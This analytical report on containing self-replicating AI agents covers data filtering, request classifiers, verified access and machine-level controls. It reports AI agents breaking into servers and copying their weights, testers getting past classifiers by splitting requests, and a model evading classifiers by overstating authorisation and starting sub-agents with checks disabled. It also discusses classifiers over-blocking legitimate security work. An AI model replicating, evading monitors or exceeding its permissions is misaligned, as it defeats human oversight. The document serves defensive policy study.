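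A capable coding model could probably also work out much of what it had lost. A reader objected to O'Brien that a model would reconstruct forbidden knowledge with the same reasoning that makes it useful elsewhere, so a developer can't remove the knowledge and keep the reasoning. The objection is speculative for biology, where checking a guess takes a laboratory and perhaps weeks. But a computer reports within seconds that a package is missing or that memory has run out, and Pan and colleagues' systems got past errors like these to make working copies.

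Even a filtered model's resistance to retraining depends on the removed knowledge being rare. O'Brien and colleagues expect a shortage of good data to hold attackers back, since the WMDP tests and documents cost more than $200,000 to make. But someone who wants to retrain a model in server administration can download the manuals for free.

A supporter of filtering could reply that many models don't need this knowledge. The insurance company's assistant doesn't, as long as a human engineer moves it. Sarah Edwards, a British MP quoted in the discussion of O'Brien's posts, told a parliamentary hearing in October 2026 that models for public services might need to handle only very specific tasks, which would make them easier to contain. With removable modules, a developer could offer a version without server skills at little extra cost. This is a good idea for models that only talk to customers,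 but it wouldn't help with coding agents, which are the most likely to have both the skill to replicate and access to other machines.

### Experiments on computing knowledge

No published experiment seems to have filtered server administration out of a model's training data and measured any loss in programming ability. The closest experiment is by Roland and colleagues, who trained models with 800 million parameters. The material they withheld included about 40 million tokens of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. The models still trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, other papers and ordinary program code. On this general material, the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model does after 99% of its training.

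So leaving out academic work on computer security does very little harm to a model's performance. However, the web pages and code presumably still contained plenty of installation instructions. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could write a program or run a server, and combined code with everything else in one score. Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

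Knowledge of hacking looks easier to separate from general computing knowledge than knowledge of administration does. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes training a finished model to fail questions on offensive hacking while still answering general computing questions almost as well as before. This result and Jin and colleagues' findings give some support to removing only the knowledge of hacking and fraud. But both studies tested hacking knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and none of Jin and colleagues' main general tests involved programming.

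A loss of administrative skill could also go unnoticed. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes removing low-quality files, including some configuration files, from a model's code data. The model's scores on standard programming tests then rose slightly. Those tests mostly involve writing short programs. Configuration files control how servers run, so a model could improve on the tests while getting worse at setting up a server.

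At least one company has tried something similar in a product. According to the discussion of O'Brien's posts, the Chinese company Moonshot says it filtered the training data for a new Kimi model, and Reuters reported that Moonshot had curbed the model's hacking ability. One participant thought the results on Moonshot's private tests looked weak. O'Brien wants to know whether developers can remove offensive hacking without harming other software skills. O'Brien says this is plausibly difficult, but that the same once seemed true of biology.

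A proper experiment would need a model that can already replicate, since otherwise there would be no ability to lose. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would do, because it sometimes succeeded in Palisade's tests and should do better without having to break in. Researchers could use Jin and colleagues' method to make three versions of it:

- one without knowledge of hacking and fraud
- one without knowledge of installing and running models
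- one without an equal amount of randomly chosen computing knowledge, to show how much damage comes from the removal itself

Each version would then try to copy itself to a machine it had login details for, first without manuals and then with them. It would also do ordinary jobs, such as fixing bugs, moving a database and restoring a backup. Finally, the researchers would retrain each version on public manuals and repeat the tests.

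Filtering out server knowledge would be worthwhile if the second version could no longer replicate but could still move a database, and giving it the manuals didn't restore its ability to replicate. The evidence so far suggests that the model would get worse at both tasks, and would recover both abilities once it could read the manuals. A bad result might also come from the removal method, so someone would eventually have to train a large model from scratch on filtered data to be sure.

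### Filtering only texts about AI replication

A narrower proposal would keep the server manuals and remove only texts about AI systems copying themselves or evading shutdown. These include research papers like Palisade's, incident reports, forum discussions and a good deal of science fiction. Server administrators would lose almost nothing. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest removing papers that describe how AI systems could deceive or sabotage people, along with texts that encourage it. They think this might make models less able and less inclined to behave that way.

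The best evidence on whether filtering changes what a model is inclined to do comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. The bad action usually served some purpose such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. A model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Another model chose it 31% of the time after the researchers removed most discussion of AI and of evil machines, 9.3% of the main training data. After some further training, the two models averaged 49% and 48% on general tests.

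Adding texts worked much better than removing them. When the researchers left the ordinary data alone and added made-up documents about AI systems that behave well, bad choices fell to 9%. This fits a 2025 guess by O'Brien and colleagues that filtering works on precise facts found in few documents but not on tendencies, which a model can show without any particular knowledge.

One of Tice and colleagues' results counts against filtering. A model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI systems at first made more bad choices (51%) than a model trained on ordinary data, but it made fewer after the usual later training in helpfulness and safety. The researchers suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. If so, removing every story about an escaping AI might make it harder to teach a model not to escape.

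All of these figures measure answers to questions. Models this small can't use tools well enough to replicate, so their answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do with access to a server. Tice and colleagues also removed far more than the narrow proposal would, and nobody knows how much of the improvement came from removing the texts about escape and shutdown.

Some of these texts do contain knowledge useful to a rogue agent. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed discussions of monitoring could help a model work out when someone is watching its reasoning. O'Brien worries similarly about the post-mortems of a recent incident involving OpenAI, which will end up in future models' training data unless developers filter them out. It makes sense to leave such material out of the training data for general-purpose models, because it might help an agent stay hidden and few customers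 would miss it.

An agent could still copy itself, because it doesn't need to have read about AI replication to move a large file and start a program. Palisade's agents got the idea from their prompt. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' load test copied themselves just to speed up a slow service, and would presumably do the same even if they had never read a story about an escaping computer.

### Models that are already public

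Filtering a new model does not change the open-weight models already released, such as Qwen3.6-27B, and nobody can recall the copies people have. Someone who wanted to release a replicating agent could use one of these if it was capable enough. Filtering would matter more if defences improved until the older models could no longer get into any system or stay hidden.

O'Brien now says that filtering alone is "insufficient for open-weight safety" and that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve. O'Brien wants research into models that can't reason about a forbidden subject even when given the facts. That would be valuable when the subject is weapons, but an agent that couldn't reason about installation instructions would be useless to anyone who runs a server.

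## Screening requests and vetting users

An AI company that leaves knowledge of server administration in its model can still limit what people do with that knowledge, as long as it runs the model itself. It can use refusals, classifiers and identity checks, review whole sessions, and route suspicious requests to a weaker model. Anthropic combined all of these measures when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because it thought people could do serious damage with the model's hacking skills. It gave a small group of trusted customers Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

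### What a request reveals

A provider can learn almost nothing from a single request to copy a folder to another server and start the program inside it, because an engineer or a thief could have sent the same request.

A whole session reveals more than a single request. If the agent has already searched a network for weak machines, guessed a password and deleted the record of its visit, the copying looks like part of an attack. But a penetration tester's session can contain the same steps. An agent that copies itself to a fraudulently rented server may also only install software during the session.

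The model usually can't tell who owns the machine. It gets an address and a login, and a stolen password works as well as one the owner issued. The user can say that the owner agreed, but the model can't ask the owner. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September update, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of the company's models.

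| Measure | What it works from | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The conversation, and what the agent has read and done so far | Whether the user's explanation is true |
| Classifier | Requests, answers and the material the model reads | Work that someone divides among separate conversations |
| Session review | The order of events in a session, or in many sessions from one account | What the user does with other tools or accounts |
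| Routing to a weaker model | The classifier's verdict | Whatever the classifier missed |
| Verified access | Who the customer is and what work they say they do | Whether they have permission for a particular machine |

Anthropic runs classifiers on the files, search results and stored memories that Claude Opus 5 reads, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. If an administrator asks an agent to read the logs after a break-in, the intruder's commands in those logs may set off a classifier.

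Reviewing sessions requires stored records. Anthropic introduced a rule to keep all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. This helps investigators, but Air and colleagues report that each copy in their experiments took only 30 to 60 minutes, so a reviewer who reads the session the next day is too late to prevent the copying.

The customer may be a better reviewer than the provider. In September Anthropic announced a system that will let business customers keep these records in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*. The insurance company's security staff can look up whether the company rents a particular server, but Anthropic's staff can't.

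### Refusals in Palisade's experiments

Palisade's experiments, in which agents had to break into a machine before copying a model there, provide refusal counts for ten models.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 56% |
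| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first target | 124 | 77 | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second target | 114 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third stage | 421 | 327 | 78% |

The last three rows show that a model's refusal rate is not fixed. The same Qwen model refused most runs at two stages and none at the other, although the job was much the same. Air and colleagues found that refusals depended on how they described the task. Refusals don't follow ability either, since Opus 4.6 was the best at the task but refused only four of its 40 runs.

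A user can also ask again. If a model refuses 78% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of ten refusals in a row is 0.78 to the tenth power, or about 8%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will tend to refuse it again, but a high refusal rate still offers less protection than it seems to. A provider can suspend an account after repeated refusals, but nobody can do that to a person running an open-weight model at home.

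Because the Qwen models objected only to the break-in, they would probably refuse less often if they already had a valid login.

### What Anthropic's classifiers block

Fable's classifiers work in two stages. A small program called a probe uses the numbers the model computes internally to pick out traffic that seems to concern cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads that traffic, and the classifiers use both results to determine whether to block it.

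Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories, which place different parts of replication very differently.

| Category | Examples that matter for replication | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Worms and other self-spreading programs, evading security software, removing stolen data | Block for everyone |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking in, moving from one machine to the next, keeping access | Block for general users |
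| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | General IT, networking and cloud administration, installing updates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The classifiers should allow an engineer to move the insurance company's assistant, because that is cloud administration. They should also have stopped Palisade's agents when they broke in. If an agent already had a login and copied itself once, its activity would look like the engineer's. If its copies kept copying themselves, they would be a self-spreading program, but a classifier would need records from several machines to detect that. These classifiers don't cover fraud, although Anthropic has separate ones for some related subjects.

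The categories therefore roughly match the narrower target of hacking and concealment, and they don't restrict ordinary administration. For the high-risk group, Anthropic says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It blocks this work for general users until it has a better way to limit access to people it can trust.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also interrupts more legitimate work. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model.

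Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own tests. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours trying to obtain working exploits, and never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 partial successes, and in ten of them the testers had split the job into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually.

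That method should work better for replication with a valid login, because building an exploit involves a difficult step that looks suspicious even on its own, and logging in to copy a model does not. Anthropic includes self-replication in a test where an automated attacker gets 400 tries against the safeguards and learns after each one whether it was blocked. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 on the test as a whole.

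Safeguards of this kind have improved, but they do not reliably stop a skilled person. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past the safeguards on many kinds of harmful request, in every system the institute had tested by late 2025. For biological misuse, however, finding a universal jailbreak took about 40 times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier.

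### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate classifier will be wrong most of the times it flags something if bad requests are rare enough. Let p be the share of requests that are bad, r the share of bad requests the classifier catches, and f its false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests it wrongly flags. Correct flags make up rp of all requests, and false flags make up f(1 − p). The share of flags that are right is therefore

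rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

In this invented example, a provider receives ten million requests a day, and ten of them would help an AI system replicate without permission, so p is one in a million. The table compares two classifiers that both catch 95% of the bad requests. The broad classifier wrongly flags one legitimate request in 1,000, and the one with a more distinctive target wrongly flags one in 100,000.

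| | Broad target (f = 0.001) | Distinctive target (f = 0.00001) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests caught per day | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Legitimate requests flagged per day | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 0.1% | About 9% |

If each flag took a person five minutes to review, the broad classifier would need about 104 reviewers working eight-hour days, while the other would need one reviewer working slightly longer than eight hours. Catching more of the bad requests would hardly change this, because even a classifier that caught all ten would still raise the same 10,000 false flags. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate f would have to fall below one in a million.

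A classifier that flagged requests to copy a model to another machine and start it would resemble the broad one, since engineers do this every day. A classifier that flagged requests to hide a model from the machine's owner would have far fewer legitimate requests to flag by mistake, but it would miss replication that involves no hiding. If only three of the ten bad requests involved hiding, it would catch about 2.85 a day, and the share of its flags that are correct would drop to about 3%.

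A provider can reduce false flags without narrowing what it screens for by checking requests in two stages, as Anthropic does. If the probe sends 1% of legitimate requests to a second classifier, which wrongly blocks 0.1% of those, f is 0.00001. The provider can also judge sessions instead of individual requests. Suppose the ten million requests form 200,000 sessions and all ten bad requests belong to one of them. A reviewer who wrongly flags one legitimate session in 1,000 would produce about 200 false flags a day instead of 10,000, though some of the copying might be over by the time the session looked suspicious.

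### Sending requests to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. This makes a mistaken flag less harmful, because an administrator who asks for help with a firewall still gets an answer from a capable model.

Routing requests to a weaker model makes sense for hacking skills that only the strongest models have. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 is no more useful for cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently divert those tasks. But copying a model doesn't require the strongest one. The older Opus 4.6 usually succeeded in Palisade's tests. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards against hacking, but it would presumably still help with an installation.

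### How often the safeguards interrupted legitimate work

At the launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags, and it also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to train rival models on Fable's answers. The rate of mistaken interruptions must therefore have been lower, though a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took the figure for a false-positive rate.

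The false-flag rate is also much higher per session than per request. If a session contains 50 requests and the classifiers wrongly flag one request in 1,000, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. The session length is invented, but the calculation suggests that the broad classifier in the earlier example was not unrealistically bad.

The average is a poor measure of how often the safeguards interrupted the people they affected most. If security work made up 4% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt every security session and the overall figure could still be below 5%. The practitioner in SecurityBrief said that ordinary security terms, such as CVEs (catalogue numbers for known software flaws), frequently triggered the switch to Opus 4.8.

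Other users had similar complaints. Matt Suiche, who works at the security start-up Tolmo, told TechCrunch that asking Fable to "write secure code" was enough to get the weaker model, according to The Context (2026). Suiche thought the system reacted to keywords. Anthropic's description of the two stages doesn't support that explanation, but a classifier that had learned to flag a subject could behave similarly.

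Some complaints came from people maintaining their own machines. A Claude Code user who publishes as yurukusa kept a guide to wrongly blocked work, such as auditing one's own systems and installing software on one's own circuit boards. The guide dates from just before Fable's release, so it concerns earlier models. These users were authorized to do the work because they owned the machines, but the classifier had no way to verify that.

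### The June suspension and later changes

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. Exporters of hacking tools can check a customer before shipping, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the government had lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

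Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says every other model it tried, including several much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the incident, but if its tests are right, the classifier interrupts programmers more often and provides very little protection. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* complained that the guardrails still flagged defensive work.

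The September update reversed some of this. Anthropic said people using Fable 5.1 for programming could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. It still diverts requests for penetration testing and exploit writing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interruptions as a major criticism from developers. It cites Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions.

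Anthropic also measured how often its models mistakenly blocked defensive work. It sampled security-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. The method is reasonable, but the language model that sorted the sessions also had to infer intent from the text, so it would have counted an attacker's session as legitimate if it looked defensive enough. The sample also left out server work unrelated to security, so it doesn't show how often an engineer moving a model would be interrupted.

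### Verified access

A provider can avoid some of these limits by checking who the user is. OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April it expanded to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work.

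Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, only to selected organisations that protect important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. SC Media reports that Anthropic announced 150 more organisations about a week before Fable's release. According to Scientific American, Mozilla used the preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which it later fixed. Mozilla might not have had this substantial benefit if Anthropic could only have released the model to everyone or to nobody.

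By October, Anthropic had three tiers of verified access for security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* asks applicants to identify themselves, describe their work and confirm that they meet security standards. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days and can withdraw access later. It considers the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or force a customer to share them, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

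These checks can deter misuse, since a verified customer who attacks someone has already given their name. They can also spare many defenders the false flags of a strict classifier. But they don't show whether a customer has permission to access the next machine. OpenAI says on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

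### Small firms, students and volunteers

Large organisations find it easiest to pass these checks. Individuals can apply only for Anthropic's lowest tier, called Defense Access, and need a paid plan. The tier for penetration testing and similar work accepts only organisations, so a student learning to test networks can't get it, and a volunteer who looks for flaws in free software can get it only if an organisation applies.

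A small security firm's verified access covers only its own systems, so it must apply again for each service in which its staff use the model on a client's systems. It must confirm six security commitments and have a company officer sign off. By 15 December 2026, customers in the lowest tier must also adopt login methods that resist phishing and stop using API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model. These are good security practices, but they are harder for a small firm to adopt than for a bank, which already has staff to set them up.

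Verification has sometimes been quick. The security researcher Helton describes getting approval a few days after applying in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Others had trouble applying. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a developer of security software describes being sent back and forth between Anthropic and Cursor. Cursor replied that it would offer verification to enterprise teams first. The October rules include a procedure for people who use Claude through another company's tool, but it applies only if that company takes part.

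Anthropic has also tried to reduce the burden on volunteers by setting aside $35 million in credits in August for organisations that help secure open-source software. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) also describes products that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. The customer can't ask the model for an exploit, so fewer people need full verification. This approach works for scanning code but suits server administration less well, because there the customer wants the agent to act on a machine rather than report on it.

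Vetting users seems worthwhile for exploit writing because relatively few people need it, many of them can show why, and a mistake could do serious damage. Providers should still give individuals and small firms a realistic way to qualify, or the best defensive tools will go to organisations that are already well protected.

The case is much weaker for installing and starting models. If 300,000 administrators applied and each application took half an hour to review, a provider would need about 150,000 hours, or around 80 people working for a year. A large AI company could afford that, but nearly all the applicants would qualify, and approval would show little more than that they run servers.

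Vetting also checks the account holder, but an agent that replicates on its own initiative may be working for an honest customer. If that customer has verified access, the agent would face fewer blocks. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases of it starting sub-agents with permission checks turned off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to escape. Stricter identity checks would not have prevented any of them.

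## Controlling machines, models and acts instead of knowledge

The law treats an engineer and a thief differently because of what they do, though both may know the same things about servers. Governments and companies could likewise control the acts, machines and models involved in AI replication without restricting the knowledge, as the measures below do.

| Control | What triggers it | Who applies it | Ordinary work it burdens |
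|---|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse law | Access to a machine without permission | Police, prosecutors and courts | Security research without a clear agreement |
| Cloud identity checks | A customer opening an account | Cloud companies | Renting a server |
| Limits on agents | An agent exceeding its permissions or budget | The company running the agent | Automated deployment, which has to wait for approval |
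| Device security | The sale or installation of a device | Manufacturers and owners | Setting up and updating devices |
| Detection | Unexpected transfers, programs or network traffic | The owner of the machine or network | Moving and starting models |
| Weight security and export controls | Access to the weights, or their transfer abroad | Developers and export officials | Research on the model, and running it in other countries |
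| Capability thresholds | A test result | Developers | Releasing capable coding models |

### Who is responsible for a break-in

Laws against computer misuse already depend on permission, the test that best separated an escaped agent from the insurance company's assistant. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and take information from it or damage it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers people who know their access is unauthorised. Neither law depends on technique, so ordinary administrators have little to fear from them. Security researchers have more reason to worry, though since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge those who act in good faith.

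The American law is weaker when an agent already has a valid login. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database even though his reason for using it was bad. By the same reasoning, an agent that disobeys its owner by copying itself to a server it is allowed to log in to probably doesn't break this part of the law. Most of the replication experiments gave the agents this kind of access.

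Intent is a bigger problem. Someone who tells an agent to break into a server is guilty, just as if they had used any other tool. But if a customer asks for something harmless and the agent breaks into a server to do it, perhaps nobody has committed a crime, because the agent can't stand trial and neither the customer nor the developer intended the break-in. The victim could still sue, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't allow suits for negligent software design. Under ordinary negligence or product liability law, the victim would usually have to show that someone was careless or that the product was defective.

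The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would fill much of this gap by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

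Other proposals assign responsibility differently. A bill on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website treats AI systems as products and defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates one, even for personal purposes, which would include someone running an agent at home. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, would make developers of the most advanced models pay for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or that the system acted without human control. The bill would not help someone whose server merely hosted an unwanted copy for a week, because that harm would not be catastrophic.

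All of these laws work better when somebody can trace the harm to its source. If a copy three machines along a chain does damage, its files may show which model it is but not who launched the first one. Liability could still give developers a reason to contain their agents beforehand. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that governing advanced AI only through liability after the fact is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse." Society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks, so Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check their work before any harm occurs. This seems right for replication, since a court that awards money for the harm still can't recall an agent that is spreading.

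### Identity checks at cloud companies

Cloud companies are well placed to ask who is renting their machines. In January 2024 BIS, the US export control agency, proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers identify, assess and track their foreign customers (Egan, Simon et al., *Know Your Cloud Customer*, 2024). Under the rule, BIS could also restrict or forbid business with particular foreigners, or with places where people had used American cloud services for cyberattacks.

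The proposal covered any service that provides processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly every rented server fits that description. Resellers abroad would also have had to verify and document their customers' identities, which could be a lot of work for a small hosting company.

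BIS does not seem to have issued a final rule. The proposed requirement that providers report foreigners who train large AI models was based on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The proposed identity checks are based on a 2021 order, so BIS could still adopt them.

Such a rule would make it harder for an agent to rent servers under a false name. It would also let the provider find and switch off every machine linked to one identity, which is probably its main advantage over trying to keep models ignorant of identity fraud. But the proposal was about foreign customers, and an escaped agent might be using an American company's account, in which case the check would correctly identify an honest customer. An agent that hijacks machines never opens an account, and one that pays in cryptocurrency can look for a provider in a country without such rules.

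### Permissions and spending limits

The company that runs an agent can limit it much more precisely than a cloud provider can. The insurance company's assistant answers customers by sending requests to an inference server, and it doesn't need to read the file of weights to do that. If the weights are in an account that the assistant can't open, it can't copy them, however much it knows about copying files. It might still download the same model from a public site, as some of Palisade's agents did, so the company would also have to restrict which sites the assistant can reach.

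A spending limit caps the number of copies, so the agent couldn't rent a hundred machines, though it could still do damage with one. Hardware for the largest Qwen model in Palisade's experiments costs $120 to $192 a day. When the company moves its assistant to a bigger server, it needs two machines for a day. If the limit always covers two, the agent could spend the spare money on an unauthorised copy. There is normally no spare money if the limit covers one machine and an employee raises it for the day of the move.

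AI companies use stricter versions of these controls. Anthropic (2026) still publishes non-binding plans from 2024 that include allowing only approved software to run on staff computers. An agent that could list every step of installing an inference server could still be unable to start one on such a computer. Developers would also have to wait for approval to try a new tool.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a better idea of how burdensome such controls can be. After an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI isolated risky research work from the internet and reduced standing privileges (permissions that stay in place when not in use). It designed the isolation so that breaching one part would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI says this work caused "great cost and delays",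 and in August 2026 a significant number of its research jobs were still on hold.

An insurance company wouldn't need such elaborate controls for a customer assistant. An agent that deploys software is harder to control because its job requires permission to create machines, copy files and start programs. Its employer can have an employee approve each new machine, but if there are too many approvals, the employee might as well do the job.

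### Televisions and other cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to spread on household devices, whose owners rarely manage permissions. Better security would address the easiest condition in their worm experiment, in which the imitation devices required no login.

Since April 2024 Britain has banned manufacturers and importers from selling most connected consumer devices with a default password that is easy to guess or the same on every unit. The ban burdens ordinary work very little, and it would be a good idea even if no AI model ever tried to copy itself. But it applies only to sales, and nobody is likely to repair the millions of old routers and unbranded television boxes already in people's homes. Sellers of $55 boxes also often disappear before anyone can make them provide updates.

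### Looking for copies

Air and colleagues list the traces a replicating agent can leave: large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics processors, new inference server programs and network scanning. They also explain why these signs are harder to use than they look. Their agents moved the weights with three different copying methods or downloaded them from Hugging Face, and each copy had its own folders, start-up scripts and settings, so a rule that matched one particular set of commands would miss many of the copies. Flagging every large transfer followed by a new inference server would cause far too many false alarms, because companies that run AI routinely do the same thing.

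The chance of noticing a copy depends on where it runs. At an insurance company with one approved model on one server, a second inference server is unusual, and a simple list of what should be running is enough to find it. At a cloud company that rents graphics processors to thousands of AI developers, new inference servers are routine, and nobody at the company knows which ones the customers meant to start.

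Another difficulty is that an AI can copy itself faster than companies typically detect intruders. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of ten days for the median detection time, while Palisade's chain made three copies in 161 minutes, or about one every 54 minutes. At that rate, an unbroken chain would make nearly 270 copies in ten days. A real chain would almost certainly fail or run out of suitable machines long before that, but fewer copies could still be a nuisance.

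An AI company can react much faster because it can watch the model as well as the machine. OpenAI checks the model's internal activity at every word fragment and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. An agent as quick as Palisade's could finish its first copy in that hour, but probably not a long chain of copies. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which OpenAI can afford but a small company might not.

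Some forms of detection don't have to separate suspicious activity from routine work. Anthropic's 2024 plans include planting fake model weights on its network. Employees would have no reason to open these files, so nearly every alert would deserve attention. But this method would catch only an agent that went looking for weights and opened the fake ones.

### Guarding the weights

A closed model can't make a complete copy of itself without its weights, so keeping them in a few protected places would prevent this kind of replication even if the model were excellent at systems administration. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary safety rules, strictly limited copies of weights on its networks and allowed storage only on approved systems. The 2024 plans went further, calling for access to be temporary, as narrow as possible and authorised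 by more than one person, with an employee approving each request on a hardware device.

These rules burden only a few researchers at each AI company, so weight security interferes less with ordinary administration than most of the other controls do. How well it protects the weights depends on which attackers the company plans for. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its main security standard did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Its reasons concerned human employees, but an AI agent that works inside the company all day has much of an insider's access. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a goal that covers such agents and would apply once AI can automate much of AI research. The company would record all critical development work and search the records for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

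Governments have tried to control the export of model weights. In January 2025 BIS announced an export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as part of a larger rule on AI chips. Like the Wassenaar limit on fast computers, this control set a numerical threshold that an exporter could check. BIS exempted open-weight models, much as the Wassenaar controls exempt anything already public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule.

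China published a draft of its own in October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would restrict running the listed models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that developers have already made public in papers or open-source releases. The Chinese government had trade and misuse in mind, not escaping agents, and export controls like these fit replication poorly. Palisade's chain crossed three borders with a public Chinese model, and neither country's rule would have required a licence for the weights. If an agent copied a secret model to a second server in the same city, export controls would not apply because nothing would have been exported.

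### Why two companies dropped replication as a trigger

AI companies can also tie safeguards to what a model can do. The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in 2023, made the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously one of the thresholds for a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. In October 2024 the company replaced that threshold with a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically trigger the safeguards. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require ASL-3.

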